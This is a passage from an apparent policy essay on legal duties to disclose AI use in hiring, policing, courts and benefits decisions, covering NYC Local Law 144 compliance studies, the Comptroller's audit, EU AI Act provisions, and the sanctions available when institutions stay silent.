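| GDPR, Article 22 | Was the decision based solely on automated processing? | Probably not | Since May 2018 |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Did the company draw strongly on someone else's score? | Possibly, but she lacks the figures | Ruling of December 2023 |
| Local Law 144 | Did the output stand alone, outweigh every other criterion or overrule a conclusion? | No | Enforced since July 2023 |
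| California privacy rules | Did technology replace or substantially replace human judgement? | Probably not | Compliance date 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Did a listed system make the decision or assist in it? | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Was the decision taken on the basis of the output, with significant effects? | Arguable | In practice, from 2 December 2027 |

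The manager's personal reasons hide the ranking from Marta and are also the company's best evidence that a human made the decision. Under five of the six tests, those reasons help the company argue that it owes her no notice or explanation. They are irrelevant only under Article 26(11), where the duty depends on whether the company used the system, not on how much the system mattered.

### What 391 employers posted

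New York's law is the only one of these hiring rules with substantial published evidence on compliance. About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators for *Null Compliance* (2024) posed as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

These figures don't mean that 97 per cent of the employers broke the rule on notices. Some may not have used AI in hiring. Others may have used it but decided, like Marta's company, that it didn't carry enough weight for the rule to apply. Employers could also have complied by sending notices by email or post. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty. An outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

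The range of possibilities is wide. The table is based on the assumptions that every employer that posted a notice had to post one and that no employer sent its notices privately.

| | If 50 employers had to post a notice | If 300 employers had to |
|---|---|---|
| Posted one | 13 | 13 |
| Broke the law | 37 | 287 |
| Exempt | 341 | 91 |
| Share of missing notices that are breaches | 10% | 76% |

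The students would have seen the same 13 notices in either case. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need internal access to the 378 companies without notices to learn which tools they use and how managers weigh the results.

The published audits are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Each one gives an impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In the city's example, software selects 48 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women, so the ratio for women is 0.979. American employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, and nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above that. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

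### The Comptroller's audit

A later official audit suggests that the problem persisted after that early study. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. Auditors made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. The department had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

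Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Complaints were very rare, and DCWP hadn't investigated why. One reason may be that its instructions say a complaint should include the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

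All 32 companies had published an audit, so the department was checking those that had come forward. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But people who don't know about the tools are unlikely to complain, so the department would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations in the audit.

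That position may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, which an investigator needs to examine a company that discloses nothing. City & State (2026) reported that in August the Comptroller criticised the city government's reporting of its own AI on related grounds, because the city relies on its agencies to say which tools they use. The city answered that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

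### Face searches and courtrooms

Several states have avoided the question of influence in criminal cases by requiring disclosure whenever facial recognition is used. A 2020 Washington State law requires government agencies to tell criminal defendants, in good time before trial, that they used a facial recognition service on them. Colorado passed a similar rule in 2022. Maryland's 2024 law requires prosecutors to disclose the search, including the name of the system and the databases it searched. Under any of these laws, a prosecutor could not withhold the fact of a search because it was only a lead.

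A duty to tell defendants before trial might never have applied to Porcha Woodruff, who went to jail on a warrant and whose case prosecutors dropped before any trial. To cover cases like hers, police would also have to tell the magistrate who signs the warrant. Willie Lynch asked for the photographs of the people police had ignored, and a duty that covered only the results they followed up would not have given him those.

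Defendants face the same uncertainty as New York's job seekers, because when police disclose no search, they may not have run one or they may have broken the law. But an auditor could check by comparing the disclosures in court files with the search records that Washington requires agencies to keep for audit.

Courts have made rules for the people who file documents with them, mostly after lawyers filed briefs with invented citations. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in northern Texas ordered lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked what it drafted. The federal appeals court above his proposed a similar rule that year but dropped it in 2024. Lawyers are already responsible for the accuracy of what they file, and an opponent can look up a citation without knowing who or what wrote it.

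Disclosure rules are weaker for judges, and the origin of their reasons is harder to check. A 2025 California rule requires court policies to mandate disclosure when a work given to the public consists entirely of AI output, so editing one paragraph could remove the duty. The rule doesn't cover judges deciding cases. A separate standard advises them only to consider disclosing their use of AI. According to official guidance, judges in England and Wales generally have no duty to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment.

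In two American cases from 2025, AI use was discovered without a disclosure mandate. Federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew orders after lawyers noticed serious errors, and later told a US senator that members of their staff had used AI. As with the invented football match in Birmingham, people noticed because the AI had made an obvious mistake.

### Objections to disclosure

Even an employer that obeys the law may fail to inform applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the New York study by one of the study's partners, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. The city lets employers post a single notice on the jobs page of their website, without naming a position. A cautious employer could leave one there permanently, whether or not it uses a tool, so applicants couldn't tell from the notice whether a tool was in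 use.

This is a good objection to general notices, but it is weaker against a sentence in Marta's rejection letter such as "Software ranked your application 64th of 80 before the manager read it." She has a reason to read that letter. Even if most applicants ignored the sentence, a few could show it to a lawyer, a journalist or a regulator, who could then ask about the other applicants.

Disclosure may also harm those who are honest. Experiments have found that it reduces trust, and *Null Compliance* points out that a published audit can supply evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. The fines do little to offset this. An employer that breaks New York's law for 200 days risks at most $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 199, or $299,000 in total. If the chance of being caught is 1 in 1,000, the expected fine is $299, so an employer whose audit would cost $10,000 (an invented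 figure) saves money by staying silent. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected fine is $14,950 and the audit is cheaper. Spot checks on silent employers would therefore do more to encourage compliance than raising a fine that employers don't expect to pay.

Institutions that look for fraud or crime worry instead that people will use disclosures to evade their methods. A claimant who knew that a model reacted to cash deposits could stop making them. But a notice that a model scored her file would not reveal what the model reacts to, and a judge can examine anything more sensitive in private.

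EU law already provides for a regulator or court to review claimed trade secrets privately. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the credit agency believed that this would expose trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see. A judge reviewing the material privately may miss a technical flaw that the claimant's own expert would have caught. To reduce that risk, the judge could appoint an independent expert or let the claimant's lawyer see the material under a duty of secrecy.

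The cost of annual audits is a fair objection, particularly for small employers, as is the cost of any duty broad enough to cover spelling checkers. But telling an applicant her rank should add little cost, because the software has already calculated it. The EU limits the burden by applying a broad trigger only to a list of important uses.

### What to do when an institution stays silent

The available sanctions differ in whom they help and in what somebody must discover before they work.

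| Sanction | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | A regulator can inspect many institutions | The money doesn't repair the individual decision |
| Exclusion of evidence | A criminal case reaches a hearing | No help to people who plead guilty or are never charged |
| Annulment | An office has refused or withdrawn something | The office can repeat the decision for the same stated reasons |
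| Shifted burden of proof | The person can show that AI was involved but not what difference it made | She still needs a first sign of the AI |
| Sworn statements | An official knows about the AI and would otherwise keep quiet | An official who doesn't know can sign honestly |
| Whistleblower protection | The use is secret or unlogged | Somebody inside has to know and be willing to report it |

Fines under the EU AI Act will be much larger than New York's. An organisation that breaches Article 26 will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That could persuade a large company to comply even if the chance of detection is small. It would be less of a deterrent to a government department, which pays from public funds.

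Excluding evidence gives police a direct reason to disclose, since they could lose the case if they don't. But it can also free a guilty person, and a court may be reluctant to exclude a gun because an affidavit left out a facial recognition search. A judge could instead exclude only the evidence that the search made less reliable, such as a witness's identification of a lookalike, and admit evidence that police would have found anyway.

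Annulment suits benefits and visa decisions better, provided that a different officer makes the new decision. An officer who saw the 0.87 score already knows which discrepancies to cite when she reconsiders the claim. One who hasn't seen the score or the first letter might approve it after ten minutes.

Shifting the burden of proof would most directly address the difficulty in Marta's case. Once she showed that the company had ranked her without telling her, the company would have to prove that it would have rejected her anyway. The company has the records, and a view the manager wrote down before seeing the ranking would be good evidence. European discrimination law has a precedent. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that once women had shown that they earned less on average, an employer with a wholly opaque pay system had to prove that it did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012),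 it held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose anything.

The same shift could reduce the uncertainty about missing notices. If regulators required every large employer to declare whether it used a hiring tool, an employer that declared nothing would be in breach. An employer claiming an exemption would have to explain it, and a false declaration would be easier to prove than a wrong opinion about how much weight it gave a ranking.

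Sworn statements work only if they are specific and signed by someone who knows what software was used. Craig Guildford could have sworn in good faith that West Midlands Police did not use AI, and the detective in *Tolbert* swore to an affidavit that called a face match an "identification". A form could ask whether any software scored, ranked, matched or summarised the person's file before the decision, and require answers from both the officer and whoever runs the office's systems.

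None of these sanctions can be applied to the use of a chatbot on a private phone unless someone discloses it, as DEA agents disclosed their secret tips. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, protecting them from dismissal and other retaliation. A clerk who saw a supervisor delete the score from a refusal letter could report it without proving that the score changed the decision.
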